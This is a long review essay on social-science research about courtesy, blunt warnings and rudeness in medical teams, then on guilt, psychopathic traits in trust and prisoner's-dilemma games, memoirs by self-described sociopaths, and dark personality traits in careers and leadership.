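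*Why didn't you just ask?* (2010) found that potential helpers also misjudge askers, underestimating how much embarrassment keeps people from asking for help. An employer who invites her staff to bring her their problems may therefore take their silence to mean that they have none.

In one of these experiments, volunteers asked strangers to vandalise a library book, and more strangers agreed than the volunteers expected. Bohns attributes such results to the awkwardness of refusing. If she is right, courtesy can lead a person to break a more important norm, because saying no would imply that the other person had asked for something improper. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, doubt that awkwardness explains most helping. They found that people who need help underestimate how willing others are to help and how good helping makes them feel. Willingness to help seems a likely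 explanation for lending a phone, but a less likely one for defacing a book.

How well the advice to ask more often works also depends on how one asks. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 students each ask ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire. Those who asked in person expected about five of the ten to agree, and seven did. Those who asked by email expected between five and six to agree, but an average of 0.2 did. In another experiment, strangers trusted people who asked in person more than people who emailed, which the askers hadn't foreseen. A client who knows his contractor is less likely to find her email suspicious, but he will still find it easier to ignore than a question asked in person.

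### Warnings too polite to understand

Courtesy can do more damage when someone has bad news to give. Jean-François Bonnefon, Aidan Feeney and Wim De Neys reviewed the evidence in *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* (2011) and concluded that politeness takes mental effort to process and leaves listeners unsure what the speaker means. This vagueness helps when a friend wants an opinion on his haircut, but it can be dangerous in a cockpit or when a patient is choosing a treatment.

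People often soften a statement with the same words they use to express doubt. A doctor who says that a patient will "possibly" lose his hearing may think the chance is small, or may be breaking the news gently. In an earlier experiment, Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006) found that people took "possibly" to mean a higher probability when a doctor was predicting deafness than when the prediction was insomnia. Participants allowed for tact when the news was worse, but they had to guess how much to allow. A patient who guesses wrong in either direction may choose the wrong treatment.

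Feeney argues in the National Post's *Wellbeing* that people become more polite as a situation becomes more serious, so their warnings are least clear when they are most needed.

A well-known example is Air Florida Flight 90, which took off from Washington in a snowstorm in 1982. During the take-off run, the first officer said more than once that an instrument reading didn't seem right. The captain said it was right, and the first officer replied that maybe it was. The plane hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, and 78 people died. Nobody can tell from the cockpit recording whether the first officer was deferring to the captain or had begun to doubt himself, and the captain had only seconds to work it out.

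The first officer needed to say clearly that they should stop, and he could have done so without insulting anyone, so this doesn't show that pilots should be rude to each other. Bonnefon and his colleagues say that researchers are still testing policies that discourage politeness in dangerous situations. Such policies could backfire if people took them as permission to be contemptuous, because rudeness causes errors too.

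### What rudeness does to other people's work

The management researchers Christine Porath and Amir Erez tested the effects of rudeness on students in *Does Rudeness Really Matter?* (2007). In one experiment, the experimenter insulted the university's students as a group. In another, volunteers met a rude stranger on their way to the laboratory. Volunteers who had been treated rudely solved fewer word puzzles, thought of fewer uses for a brick, and were less likely to help pick up things that someone had dropped than those who had not. In a later paper, Porath and Erez found that people who only witnessed rudeness also did worse.

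Riskin, Erez and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, used this method in four Israeli hospitals. Twenty-four teams, each made up of one doctor and two nurses, treated a mannequin representing a premature baby with a dangerous bowel disease. The teams believed that a visiting American expert was watching them by webcam. Thirteen randomly chosen teams heard him say over the telephone that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Ten minutes into the exercise, he added that medical staff like those he had seen in Israel wouldn't last a week in his department. He never criticised the team's own work. The other 11 teams heard neutral comments. Three judges, who didn't know which teams had heard the insults, then rated each person from 1 (failed) to 5 (excellent).

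| Average rating | Neutral comments | Rude comments |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis overall | 3.18 | 2.65 |
| Procedures overall | 3.26 | 2.77 |
| Noticing that fluid was compressing the heart | 3.18 | 2.15 |
| Resuscitation | 3.05 | 2.49 |
| Noticing breathing trouble | 3.39 | 3.20 |

The overall differences are each about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a few sentences from a stranger. But the difference in noticing breathing trouble could easily be due to chance.

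Members of the insulted teams shared less information and seemed less comfortable asking each other for help. Teams that shared less tended to make worse diagnoses, and those that asked for less help tended to perform procedures worse. Riskin and colleagues infer that rudeness harms performance partly by disrupting cooperation. That is plausible, but the experiment varied only the rudeness, and team members who couldn't work out what was wrong with the baby would also have had less information to share.

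The reported statistics overstate the strength of the evidence. The researchers randomised 24 teams but compared 72 individuals as if they were independent, although three people treating the same baby tend to succeed or fail together. If teammates' scores correlated at 0.5, the test statistic for diagnosis would fall from 2.8 to about 2.0, which is borderline significant for a sample of 24 teams.

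Riskin and colleagues also overstate the effect in their discussion, saying that rudeness explained 52% of the variation in diagnosis and 43% in procedures. Those percentages come from a model that also included information-sharing and help-seeking. Rudeness alone explained 10% of the variation in diagnosis and 11% in procedures. That is still substantial, but less than half of the 23% they cite for the effect of chronic sleep loss on doctors' performance.

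Later trials had similar results. In *Rudeness and Medical Team Performance* (2017), 39 neonatal teams took part in simulations, and this time the rude remarks came from an actor playing the patient's mother. According to *How Rudeness Affects Performance in Medicine (and probably elsewhere)*, insulted teams scored an average of 4.04 for teamwork, against 4.43 for the others. Training beforehand prevented most of the harm, but a narrative exercise afterwards had no significant effect. Daniel Katz and colleagues (2019) found that anaesthetists in training also did worse in a simulated emergency if the surgeon was rude to them. This result is a stronger replication because it came from a different research group.

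All these trials compared rude people with neutral or ordinarily polite ones. They give good reason to avoid insulting colleagues, but don't show that extra courtesy would improve anyone's work.

### Who benefits from courtesy

If the visiting expert had not insulted the teams, they would have worked better and a real baby in their care would have been safer, but the expert himself would have gained nothing. So the trials show that people work better when others don't insult them, not that polite people do better for themselves.

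Polite people can benefit too if they rely on the people they might otherwise insult. A surgeon who humiliates a nurse may not hear from her that he has left a swab inside the patient. He could be polite out of prudence, but an internalised norm would help more when he was tired and angry, or wrongly thought that she had nothing useful to tell him. None of the trials compared people who had internalised courtesy with people who were only acting politely.

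Research on the dictator game comes closer to measuring courtesy as a trait. Kun Zhao, Eamonn Ferguson and Luke Smillie divided agreeableness into politeness and compassion. *Individual Differences in Good Manners Rather Than Compassion Predict Fair Allocations of Wealth in the Dictator Game* (2017) reports that polite people shared the money more fairly, while compassion made no clear difference. In another of their experiments, compassionate people were more willing to compensate someone whom a third person had treated unfairly. Polite people therefore seem to follow the rule of fair division themselves, while compassionate people seem more inclined to help the victim when somebody else breaks it.

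This is evidence that courtesy and fairness go together in people, since the other player can't retaliate against a dictator. But the questionnaire defines politeness broadly. It includes items on taking advantage of others and being out for personal gain, as well as on insulting people and seeming pushy. Someone who admits to being out for personal gain will probably keep more of the money, whatever her manners.

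Polite players ended up with less money in the dictator game. Agreeable people also tend to earn somewhat less at work. If courtesy benefits polite people, it must do so in dealings that last longer than that game.

### Courtesy among people with a shared cause

In *Considering Considerateness*, an essay for people trying to do good on a large scale, Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argue that being friendly and reliable usually does only a little good directly, but can do much more indirectly by improving a person's reputation and making the people around her more cooperative. These indirect effects are larger if she belongs to a community with a common aim, because her conduct also affects how much members trust each other and what outsiders think of the community.

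Suppose the contractor is one of 50 volunteers who phone donors on behalf of a hospice. By being curt with a difficult donor, she saves time worth $20. He complains to his friends, and each volunteer, including her, raises $5 less. Her curtness adds $15 to her own fundraising total but reduces the hospice's by $230. Someone with a shared moral aim therefore has a stronger reason to be courteous than someone working for herself.

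The essay is an argument about likely consequences and doesn't measure the size of the reputation effects. In an extract published by Giving Compass, its authors accept that considerateness has drawbacks and people should sometimes be inconsiderate. A volunteer who discovers that the treasurer is stealing shouldn't keep quiet to spare his feelings. A community that prizes courtesy may also hear less criticism of its plans, so it needs members who can disagree openly without contempt.

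In *Considerateness*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2011) describes a considerate act as one meant to benefit another person with little sacrifice to oneself, such as holding a door open for a stranger. By that standard, keeping quiet about a theft or a burst pipe isn't considerate, because it does little to benefit the other person.

### A direct request that is still polite

Suppose a client's cousin is about to cut into the kitchen wall, and the contractor thinks there is a 60% chance of a water pipe behind it. Waiting for a plumber to check would cost the client $500, and a burst pipe would cost the client $4,000. The cousin should wait if the chance of a pipe is above 12.5%.

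If she says there might possibly be a pipe somewhere around there, he may take this as about a 10% chance and tell his cousin to go ahead. The expected damage is 60% of $4,000, or $2,400, so her tact leaves him $1,900 worse off on average than if he had waited. If she says only a fool would cut there, he will understand the danger, but she will have humiliated him in front of his cousin, and he may not mention the damp patch he noticed last week.

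She could instead say, "Please don't cut there yet. I think there's a better than even chance of a water pipe behind that wall. I know your cousin has come specially, so I'll phone the plumber now and see if he can check it this afternoon." She states the request and the danger plainly, and says how sure she is, so the client doesn't have to guess whether she is doubtful or just being tactful. The courtesy is in the "please", the concern for the cousin's wasted trip, and the offer to phone.

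When she wants a favour for herself, she should be just as direct but make it easier to refuse. She could ask the client in person whether she may leave the tiles in his hall overnight, and add that they will fit in her van if he would rather not. He may be a little more likely to say no, but if he says yes, she has less reason to suspect that he agreed only because refusing felt rude.

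## Experiments and accounts from people who feel little guilt

Most of the people in these experiments probably had an ordinary conscience. Researchers have also studied people who seem to feel little guilt, including students with psychopathic traits, violent offenders, and patients with damage to one part of the brain. If guilt stops people from cheating, these groups should cheat more than others when it is safe. But they should behave about as well as others when honesty benefits them, if calculating the consequences can also stop people from cheating.

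### Measuring psychopathic traits

Psychopathy isn't a diagnosis in either of the two main psychiatric manuals, although *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* notes that judges and juries in some countries consider it when deciding sentences and parole. Psychologists treat it as a matter of degree and usually distinguish primary traits, such as callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse, from secondary traits, such as impulsiveness and a volatile lifestyle. Machiavellianism overlaps with the primary traits, but its standard questionnaire concentrates on manipulation and cynicism. For example, respondents rate how much they agree that the best way to handle people is to tell them what they want to hear.

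| Measure | Method | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy Checklist–Revised | A trained clinician interviews the person and reads their records | Callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial history |
| Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale | The person rates 26 statements | 16 on selfishness and callousness, 10 on impulsiveness |
| Psychopathic Personality Inventory | The person rates 187 statements (154 in the revised version) | Eight traits, including fearlessness and coldheartedness |
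| Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, short form | The person rates 29 statements | Manipulation, callousness, erratic living and antisocial acts |
| Mach-IV | The person rates 20 statements | Manipulation and a cynical view of people |

None of these questionnaires measures guilt on its own, and the choice of questionnaire can determine the result. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* (Gong, Brazil and colleagues, 2019) found links between behaviour and the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, but none with the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale. In *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy* (Rilling, Glenn and colleagues, 2007), 30 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* (Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues, 2021) reports that the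 men in that experiment who scored high on the Levenson scale cooperated less, but that scores on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory made no difference.

The studies also differ in whom they recruit. The prisoners are nearly all men, often with little schooling, and they may suspect the researchers of reporting to the prison. Students are younger, and few of them have extreme scores. Patients with brain injuries have usually lost other abilities along with guilt. If researchers pooled the three groups, they couldn't tell whether low guilt or one of these other differences explained the result.

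### Trust games with students and prisoners

Gong and colleagues had 63 people at a Dutch university, 50 of them women, act as trustee in 30 rounds of the trust game with different investors. Investors had €10 each, and the experimenters quadrupled any money they sent. Before deciding how much to return, the trustees guessed how much the investor expected back. At the end they rated how guilty they would have felt if they had returned less.

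On average, the trustees thought that investors expected 44% of the enlarged sum, and they returned 36%. Those with more psychopathic traits guessed about the same as the others. But they said they would have felt less guilty about returning less (a correlation of −0.33), and their choices implied that they were less averse to guilt (−0.28). They seem to have understood investors' expectations but given them less weight.

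These correlations are modest. The trait scores account for about 11% of the variation in expected guilt, and the researchers deliberately recruited many people with very high or very low scores, which tends to exaggerate a correlation. The link with money is weaker. Total scores weren't clearly related to the amount returned, and the only part of the questionnaire that was (−0.26) combines social confidence, fearlessness and calm under stress. Coldheartedness is measured on a separate scale, so although bolder trustees tended to return less, this result doesn't show that they were callous.

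In *Take the Money and Run*, Ibáñez, Sabater-Grande and colleagues (2016) had 220 Spanish students play a simpler trust game once for real money, half as investors and half as trustees. Balafoutas and colleagues ran almost the same game in two prisons on Crete.

| | Spanish students | Greek prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Investor doesn't trust | €10 each | €10 each |
| Investor trusts, trustee shares | €20 each | €20 each |
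| Investor trusts, trustee exploits | €30 for trustee, €5 for investor | €35 for trustee, €5 for investor |
| Investors who trusted | 47% | 45% |
| Trustees who shared | 63% (33 of 52) | 65% (30 of 46) |

The prisoners had more to gain than the students from exploiting their partners but shared about as often, though each prisoner knew that his partner was a fellow inmate. In both groups, an investor who trusted a stranger would have received €14 to €15 on average, compared with €10 for one who did not.

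In both studies, trustees who kept the money scored higher on primary psychopathic traits than those who shared. They also ended up richer, by €10 among the students and €15 among the prisoners, though in the Spanish game the pair together lost €5. The prisoners filled in the questionnaire after playing, and a man who has just kept €35 may find it easier to agree with cynical statements. The Spanish students had answered it earlier, so their result is more convincing. But the Levenson scale includes statements about selfishness, so it isn't surprising that people who describe themselves as selfish keep more money.

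In the prison study, 105 prisoners also played a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 7 each, two defectors got 3 each, and a lone defector got 9 while his partner got 1. About 55% cooperated, and the defectors scored higher on both primary and secondary psychopathic traits. Another 71 prisoners played a corruption game. Two "firms" each divided ten points between the quality of a public project and a bribe, and an "official" chose between the firms. Quality benefited all three players, but the official gained twice as much from a point of bribe as from a point of quality. The 11 officials who took the larger bribe scored much higher on psychopathic traits than the 12 who chose the better project, but the sample is tiny.

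Comparing scores across studies can be misleading, because some researchers apparently counted answers from 0 and others from 1. If each of the 16 answers on primary traits is worth at least 1 point, nobody can score below 16. Yet the Spanish students averaged 15.4, while the prisoners in the trust game and prisoner's dilemma averaged about 35. If the prisoners' answers were counted from 1, their average on the students' scale is about 19, close to the male students' 18.5.

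### Offenders who earned slightly more

*Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards* (Mokros, Menner and colleagues, 2008) compared 24 men diagnosed as psychopaths, from two high-security psychiatric hospitals in Germany, with 24 men from the general population. *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths* (Noll, Endrass and colleagues, 2012) repeated the prisoner's dilemma game with 28 bank traders and gives the fullest account of it.

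The players imagined a water shortage lasting 40 days. Each day they could collect their own ration or take their neighbour's as well. If both were honest, each got 5 litres. A player who cheated an honest neighbour got 8 litres and left the neighbour with none, and if both cheated they got 1 litre each. A computer played the neighbour, and it cheated only after the player had cheated twice in a row and stopped as soon as the player stopped.

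| Group | Average days cheated | Player's water | Neighbour's water | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.2 | 200 litres | 199 litres | 399 litres |
| Psychopathic patients | 4.4 | 205 litres | 181 litres | 386 litres |
| Bank traders | 12.3 | 202 litres | 148 litres | 350 litres |

The patients therefore gained about 5 litres, or 2%, and left their neighbour with 18 litres less. When Noll and colleagues compared all three groups, the differences in the players' own water narrowly missed statistical significance. The traders did more harm and gained even less, though they had no money at stake and knew that the researchers were comparing them with psychopaths.

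A player who understood how the computer played would have cheated every other day and on the last two days, and finished with 263 litres. The best of the patients got 232, and at least one got only 187, less than he would have had by never cheating. The patients may have been selfish, but they didn't exploit the computer very well. Cheating would also have lost its advantage against a less forgiving neighbour. If the computer had played ordinary tit-for-tat, a player who cheated every other day would have averaged 4 litres a day, getting 8 one day and none the next, instead of the 5 a day he could have had by never cheating.

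Fourteen of the 24 patients never cheated, so psychopathic offenders don't always take the advantages they are offered. They might have been less honest elsewhere, since the water was imaginary and a man in a secure hospital may want to look reformed. In an older experiment by Cathy Widom (1976), psychopathic men cooperated about as often as a comparison group of men.

### Guilt after a brain injury

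People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, often lose much of their concern for others. In *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* (2009), Krajbich, Adolphs and colleagues tested six patients with this damage using the dictator, ultimatum and trust games.

In the model used to measure guilt and envy, players care about unequal payoffs. Guilt here means discomfort at having more than the other person, and unlike guilt aversion, it doesn't depend on what the other person expects. A player's satisfaction is her own payoff, minus an envy weight times the amount by which she is behind, minus a guilt weight times the amount by which she is ahead. In the dictator game, she divided 50 points between herself and a stranger. While she is ahead, giving away 1 point reduces her lead by 2, so she gives only if her guilt weight is above one half.

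The patients gave away less than the control subjects, were less trustworthy, and had a lower estimated guilt weight. Krajbich and colleagues also found that the patients had normal expectations of how other people would behave, and that their choices weren't simply more erratic. Like Gong and colleagues' trustees, they seem to have understood other people well enough but cared less about treating them fairly.

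This is better evidence that low guilt causes selfish behaviour than any correlation with questionnaire scores, because the injury came first. But there were only six patients, and the injury does more than reduce guilt. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes patients who have trouble recognising fear in a face or working out what someone else feels. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that such patients reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people, which costs them money. They may feel less guilt, but their anger seems undiminished, so they are a poor model of someone who makes decisions by unemotional calculation.

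An experiment with healthy volunteers supports the link between this region and trustworthiness. *Modulating the Activity of Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex by Anodal tDCS* reports that they returned more money in an anonymous, one-round trust game while a weak electric current stimulated the region. The researchers attribute this to greater altruism, however, which would lead people to return more money even if they felt no more guilt.

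### Knowing what is wrong

Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) tested whether some people with psychopathic traits behave badly because they can't tell right from wrong. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all men living in the Netherlands. In two of the dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, you can save them by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person, and in the other, by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path.

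All three groups accepted indirect harms, such as flipping the switch, more often than direct ones, such as pushing the man. The psychopathic offenders' answers didn't differ reliably from those of the other groups, either on these dilemmas or on a questionnaire about how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. But the psychopathic offenders' levels of the stress hormone cortisol didn't rise significantly during a stressful task, while the other groups' did. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths know what is right but don't care.

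The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, though 14 men are too few to rule out a moderate difference. These men accepted direct harm more often than the other groups in 8 of the 11 dilemmas where it would help other people. They also answered the question "Would you do it?", which isn't quite the same as whether it would be wrong. The researchers inferred the second half from the men's crimes and weak emotional responses, and didn't measure whether the men cared about their answers.

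Earlier research had suggested that psychopaths lack some moral knowledge. Most people think hitting a waiter is far worse than wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, but adult psychopaths tended to judge both as equally forbidden. If they can't tell etiquette from morality, they lack a distinction that most children learn. But their mistake was to judge the pyjamas too strictly, which a prisoner might do to sound reformed. Cima and her colleagues also point out that the scenarios were written for children.

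A person who knows what counts as cheating but feels no guilt can still avoid it out of prudence, at least while other people might find out.

### Watched, unwatched and unrewarded

In an experiment by Manfred Spitzer and colleagues (2007), male volunteers played a dictator game and a version in which the other player could pay to reduce the volunteer's earnings. Most volunteers gave much more when the other player could punish them. The most Machiavellian volunteers increased their gifts the most. They also earned the most overall, because they gave little when they couldn't be punished and enough to avoid punishment when they could.

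These volunteers could follow the norm of fair division without guilt, but only when someone enforced it. *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders* found that violent offenders shared less than other people overall, but that both groups shared more when they were going to deal with the same partner repeatedly. Offenders with more psychopathic traits cooperated less in single encounters, where the partner could not repay them later.

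People who feel little guilt may treat partners according to how useful they seem, even when those partners can't punish them. Matthew Gervais and colleagues (2013) had students talk in small groups and then play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Live Science's *Why It Pays to Be a Bit of a Psychopath* reports that the conversations lasted ten minutes and the questionnaire on psychopathic traits included the statement "what matters for me is the bottom line". According to PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* (2021), students with more primary psychopathic traits tended to defect against partners who had interrupted them often or who shared few connections with them, such as a hobby, a friend or a hall of residence. The researchers think these students were sacrificing relationships that had little future value.

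This would be a sensible policy for the prudent contractor, who would be honest with a client who knows many of the neighbours and cheat one who is moving abroad. But a partner who keeps interrupting is also being rude, so some of the students may have been retaliating. Gong and colleagues describe earlier research in which people with more psychopathic traits punished unfair players more heavily than other people did and got more satisfaction from it. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* suggests that this readiness to punish may encourage other people to cooperate.

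Some of the Greek prisoners' choices also looked more like hostility than calculation. About a fifth of the 105 men had what economists call spiteful preferences. Such a man may choose 4 each over 4.4 for himself because the second option would give someone else 5.2. These men scored higher on secondary psychopathic traits than the rest.

In Hepp, Mohr and Niedtfeld's *Maladaptive personality traits as predictors of prosocial and trusting behavior* (2022), 445 participants each had €2 and could take up to €8 from a stranger. The stranger would never know who they were and couldn't respond, so they faced no punishment for taking money and no reward for kindness. One participant in ten actually received the money. People who scored higher on antagonism, a trait that includes callousness and a readiness to use others, took more. Krajbich and colleagues' patients also gave less in the dictator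 game, where generosity earned them nothing.

People low in guilt therefore seem to behave best when somebody can punish or repay them, and worst when a stranger depends entirely on their goodwill. But these comparisons come from studies of different traits in different countries, and the researchers could always see what everyone did, whereas the guardian was alone with a frightened neighbour who has dementia. The averages also hide many exceptions, such as the 14 patients in Mokros and colleagues' experiment who never took their neighbour's water.

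### Three accounts in the first person

A few people who say they feel little guilt have written about what guides their behaviour instead. Patric Gagne, a former therapist, describes in *Sociopath* (2024) stealing as a child and stabbing a classmate with a pencil. As an adult, she says, she follows society's rules because she values the life they make possible, including her home and her marriage. She doesn't think that not caring about someone's pain is a reason to cause more of it.

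Gagne also describes where this reasoning failed. When she felt nothing for long enough, a tension built up that she could relieve by doing something forbidden. Knowing the reasons against it didn't make the tension go away. For years she managed it by breaking into houses or taking cars, and tried to choose offences she thought wouldn't hurt anyone. Her rule against hurting people limited what she did, but she alone judged whether she had kept it, and the owners might have judged differently.

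M. E. Thomas is the pseudonym of an American lawyer who wrote *Confessions of a Sociopath* (2013). She is a Mormon and finds her church helpful because it has detailed rules and, as she understands it, judges her by what she does rather than what she feels. She also behaves well because it gets her what she wants. Her control is weakest when somebody challenges her. After a transit worker scolded her for using a closed escalator, she followed him through the station imagining that she would strangle him, and says she stopped only because she lost him in the crowd. She also describes manipulating people for fun.

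The neuroscientist James Fallon reports in *The Psychopath Inside* (2013) that he was studying the brain scans of murderers when he noticed his own looked similar. He had a successful career and had never been violent, but his family and friends weren't surprised. Years earlier he had taken his brother to a cave in Kenya without telling him that visitors were thought to have caught a deadly virus there. After seeing the scan, Fallon started asking himself what a good person would do, and tried to do it. He says he did this out of pride, to prove that he could, and that he still had to override a selfish first impulse.

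These accounts match the hypothetical contractors only roughly. Gagne acts mostly out of prudence, Thomas relies on other people's rules, and Fallon seems to need someone watching, even if only himself. None of them describes a settled, effortless concern for others. Each has to remember to use a substitute for guilt at the right moment, whereas guilt usually arises unprompted.

All three accounts are self-reports that readers mostly can't check. The writers had reason to make their lives sound dramatic, and deceitfulness is a psychopathic trait. A brain scan can't diagnose psychopathy, so Fallon's case is especially uncertain. People who publish successful books are also unlikely to be typical of people who feel little guilt. The accounts show that someone who reports little guilt can describe a workable set of rules, but not how often such rules work.

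### Low guilt and impulsiveness

A person with psychopathic traits might cheat because she doesn't mind hurting others, or because she can't resist a quick gain. We can learn what guilt contributes only from the first kind of cheating. Without guilt, a patient person might still keep a business partner for thirty years, but an impulsive one would ruin the partnership in a month.

The Spanish students provide some of the best evidence that researchers can separate the two. Ibáñez and colleagues analysed 15 personality scores together and found that primary psychopathic traits went with low agreeableness, while secondary traits went mainly with carelessness and poor planning. Disagreeable students were clearly less likely to share the money. A student one standard deviation more disagreeable than average had about a third of the average student's odds of sharing, which would reduce a 63% chance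 to about 38%. Careless students also seemed less likely to share, but that result could be due to chance. In the Greek trust game, the men who kept the money also had higher primary scores, but their secondary scores were only slightly higher.

Impulsiveness seems to matter more when players have to keep cooperating. In *When Do Psychopathic Traits Affect Cooperative Behavior?*, Testori, Kempf and colleagues had 314 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma online. Players who scored high on disinhibition, which is close to impulsiveness, were less likely to keep cooperating from one round to the next, although they cooperated about as often overall as other players. Rilling and colleagues also found that people with more psychopathic traits were less likely to keep cooperating once cooperation had begun. *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*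 cites earlier research in which high impulsiveness strongly predicted defection in the general population.

Other results are harder to interpret. In the Greek prisoner's dilemma and corruption game, selfish players scored higher on both kinds of trait. In the Dutch trust game, expected guilt was about as closely related to the impulsive half of the questionnaire (−0.29) as to the fearless half (−0.25). But the "impulsive" half includes the Machiavellian egocentricity scale, which measures readiness to exploit people. *The psychopath's dilemma* (Curry, Chesters and Viding, 2011) found that only particular scales of the questionnaire were related to cooperation in one-round games, and Ibáñez and colleagues identify Machiavellian egocentricity as the relevant one. People can plan carefully to exploit others, so a high score on the impulsive half doesn't necessarily mean that someone acts without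 thinking.

To find out whether prudence can replace guilt, researchers would need to study people who are callous but patient. Samples from prisons and secure hospitals probably contain few of them, because patience helps people avoid arrest.

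## Studies of careers and leadership

Callous but patient people are probably easier to find in offices than in prisons. They might do well at work, where people can often take credit for a colleague's work or break a promise without ending up in court. But colleagues have years to learn what someone is like, while partners in a laboratory game have minutes. Researchers have therefore asked whether people with weaker moral constraints perform better at work, rise further and earn more. Most measured psychopathic traits, Machiavellianism or a disagreeable personality, all of which cover more than a lack of guilt, and few measured conscience directly.

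### Dark traits and job performance

Psychologists call psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism the "dark triad". Narcissism is an inflated view of oneself and a craving for admiration. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples totalling 43,907 participants, three quarters of them from the United States. In 146 of the samples, researchers had also recorded how people behaved at work.

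Participants rated their own traits. Supervisors, colleagues or subordinates rated their job performance, unless the researchers had objective figures such as sales. The other outcome was counterproductive behaviour, which includes theft, bullying and unexcused absence. In the table, high scorers are people in the upper half for a trait. The percentages are calculated from the correlations, assuming that traits and outcomes follow bell curves. They would all be 50% if the traits made no difference.

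| Trait | Correlation with job performance | High scorers who outperform the median worker | Correlation with counterproductive behaviour | High scorers who misbehave more than the median worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −0.10 | 47% | 0.07 | 52% |
| Machiavellianism | −0.07 | 48% | 0.25 | 58% |
| Narcissism | −0.03 | 49% | 0.43 | 64% |

None of the three traits correlates positively with performance, which is evidence against the idea that a weak conscience frees people to do better work. The correlations are also too small to suggest that callousness ruins a career. Together, the traits account for about 1% of the variation in performance, compared with 28% of the variation in counterproductive behaviour.

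The link between psychopathy and misconduct is surprisingly weak, perhaps partly because many of the psychopathy samples consisted of police officers, soldiers and prison guards, and the link was weaker in jobs with authority. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that people with psychopathic traits who reach such jobs are better at controlling their impulses. Alternatively, they may misbehave in ways the questionnaires don't cover. For example, questions about theft and missed shifts wouldn't detect a police officer who provokes a suspect as an excuse to hit him.

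*Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis with similar results. People with more psychopathic traits did their tasks less well and misbehaved more. They also did less of what management researchers call organisational citizenship, which is useful work that their contracts don't require, such as helping a colleague who has fallen behind.

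### Becoming a leader and leading well

People can win promotion without being good at the new job, so Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, analysed becoming a leader and being an effective one separately, using 92 samples. People with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. These traits had a stronger, though still moderate, negative link with transformational leadership, in which a leader inspires people with a shared purpose and pays attention to each of them.

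Both of the main effects are weak. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there is no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

In some studies leaders rated their own effectiveness, and in others someone else rated it. According to the American Psychological Association, leaders with psychopathic traits received their lowest ratings from their followers. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms add that employees strongly disliked such leaders. Some of the low ratings may therefore reflect dislike rather than poor results, although employees who strongly dislike their manager will probably do less for her.

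The results also differed by sex. Men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with the same tendencies were less likely to be rated effective. Landay and Harms see a double standard and warn women against the common advice to get ahead by copying men. They may be right, but ratings alone can't show whether the raters were biased or the men and women led differently.

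The gap between reaching power and using it well is even clearer among narcissists. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2014) found that narcissistic people more often became leaders but were no more effective than others. Their extraversion explained why they rose. They rated themselves as more effective, but observers did not.

Ratings of a leader depend on who is rating and what they are rating. *Leader Narcissism and Outcomes in Organizations* describes a study of 154 managers in which supervisors rated the more narcissistic ones lower on integrity and on dealing with people. Subordinates' ratings showed no such link, and neither group rated them lower on analysis or planning. A promotion panel that relies on an interview and a business plan might therefore miss the problems that supervisors reported.

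### Power fourteen years later

Most studies of personality and success measure both at the same time, so they can't rule out that power makes people callous. Cameron Anderson, Daron Sharps and colleagues avoided this problem in *People with disagreeable personalities* (2020) by using personality questionnaires that people had filled in as students. Disagreeable people, in the paper's sense, tend to be quarrelsome, cold and selfish, and more willing than others to deceive people for their own gain.

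In the first of two studies, 457 former students of three American universities reported their rank, power at work and control over subordinates, an average of 14 years after answering the personality questionnaire. The second study followed 214 people over a similar period.

| Trait as a student | Extra power later, first study | Extra power later, second study |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more disagreeable | 0.05 standard deviations | 0.02 standard deviations |
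| One standard deviation more extraverted | 0.25 standard deviations | 0.24 standard deviations |

Extraverts clearly gained power, while being disagreeable had no detectable effect, though the first study doesn't rule out a small advantage of up to about 0.14. Being disagreeable didn't help men more than women, or people in aggressive workplaces more than those in friendly ones. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable or very agreeable ones.

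Anderson and colleagues studied four ways of gaining power: intimidating people, building political support, being generous and being competent. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which predicted more power, but they were also less generous, which predicted less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Only about a third of the people invited to the first study took part, so it could have missed many disagreeable people whose careers had collapsed and who were too embarrassed to reply. The people who replied were no more agreeable than those who didn't, which makes this somewhat less likely. Still, the sample consisted of graduates, many with business degrees, and the first study relied on their own accounts of how powerful they were.

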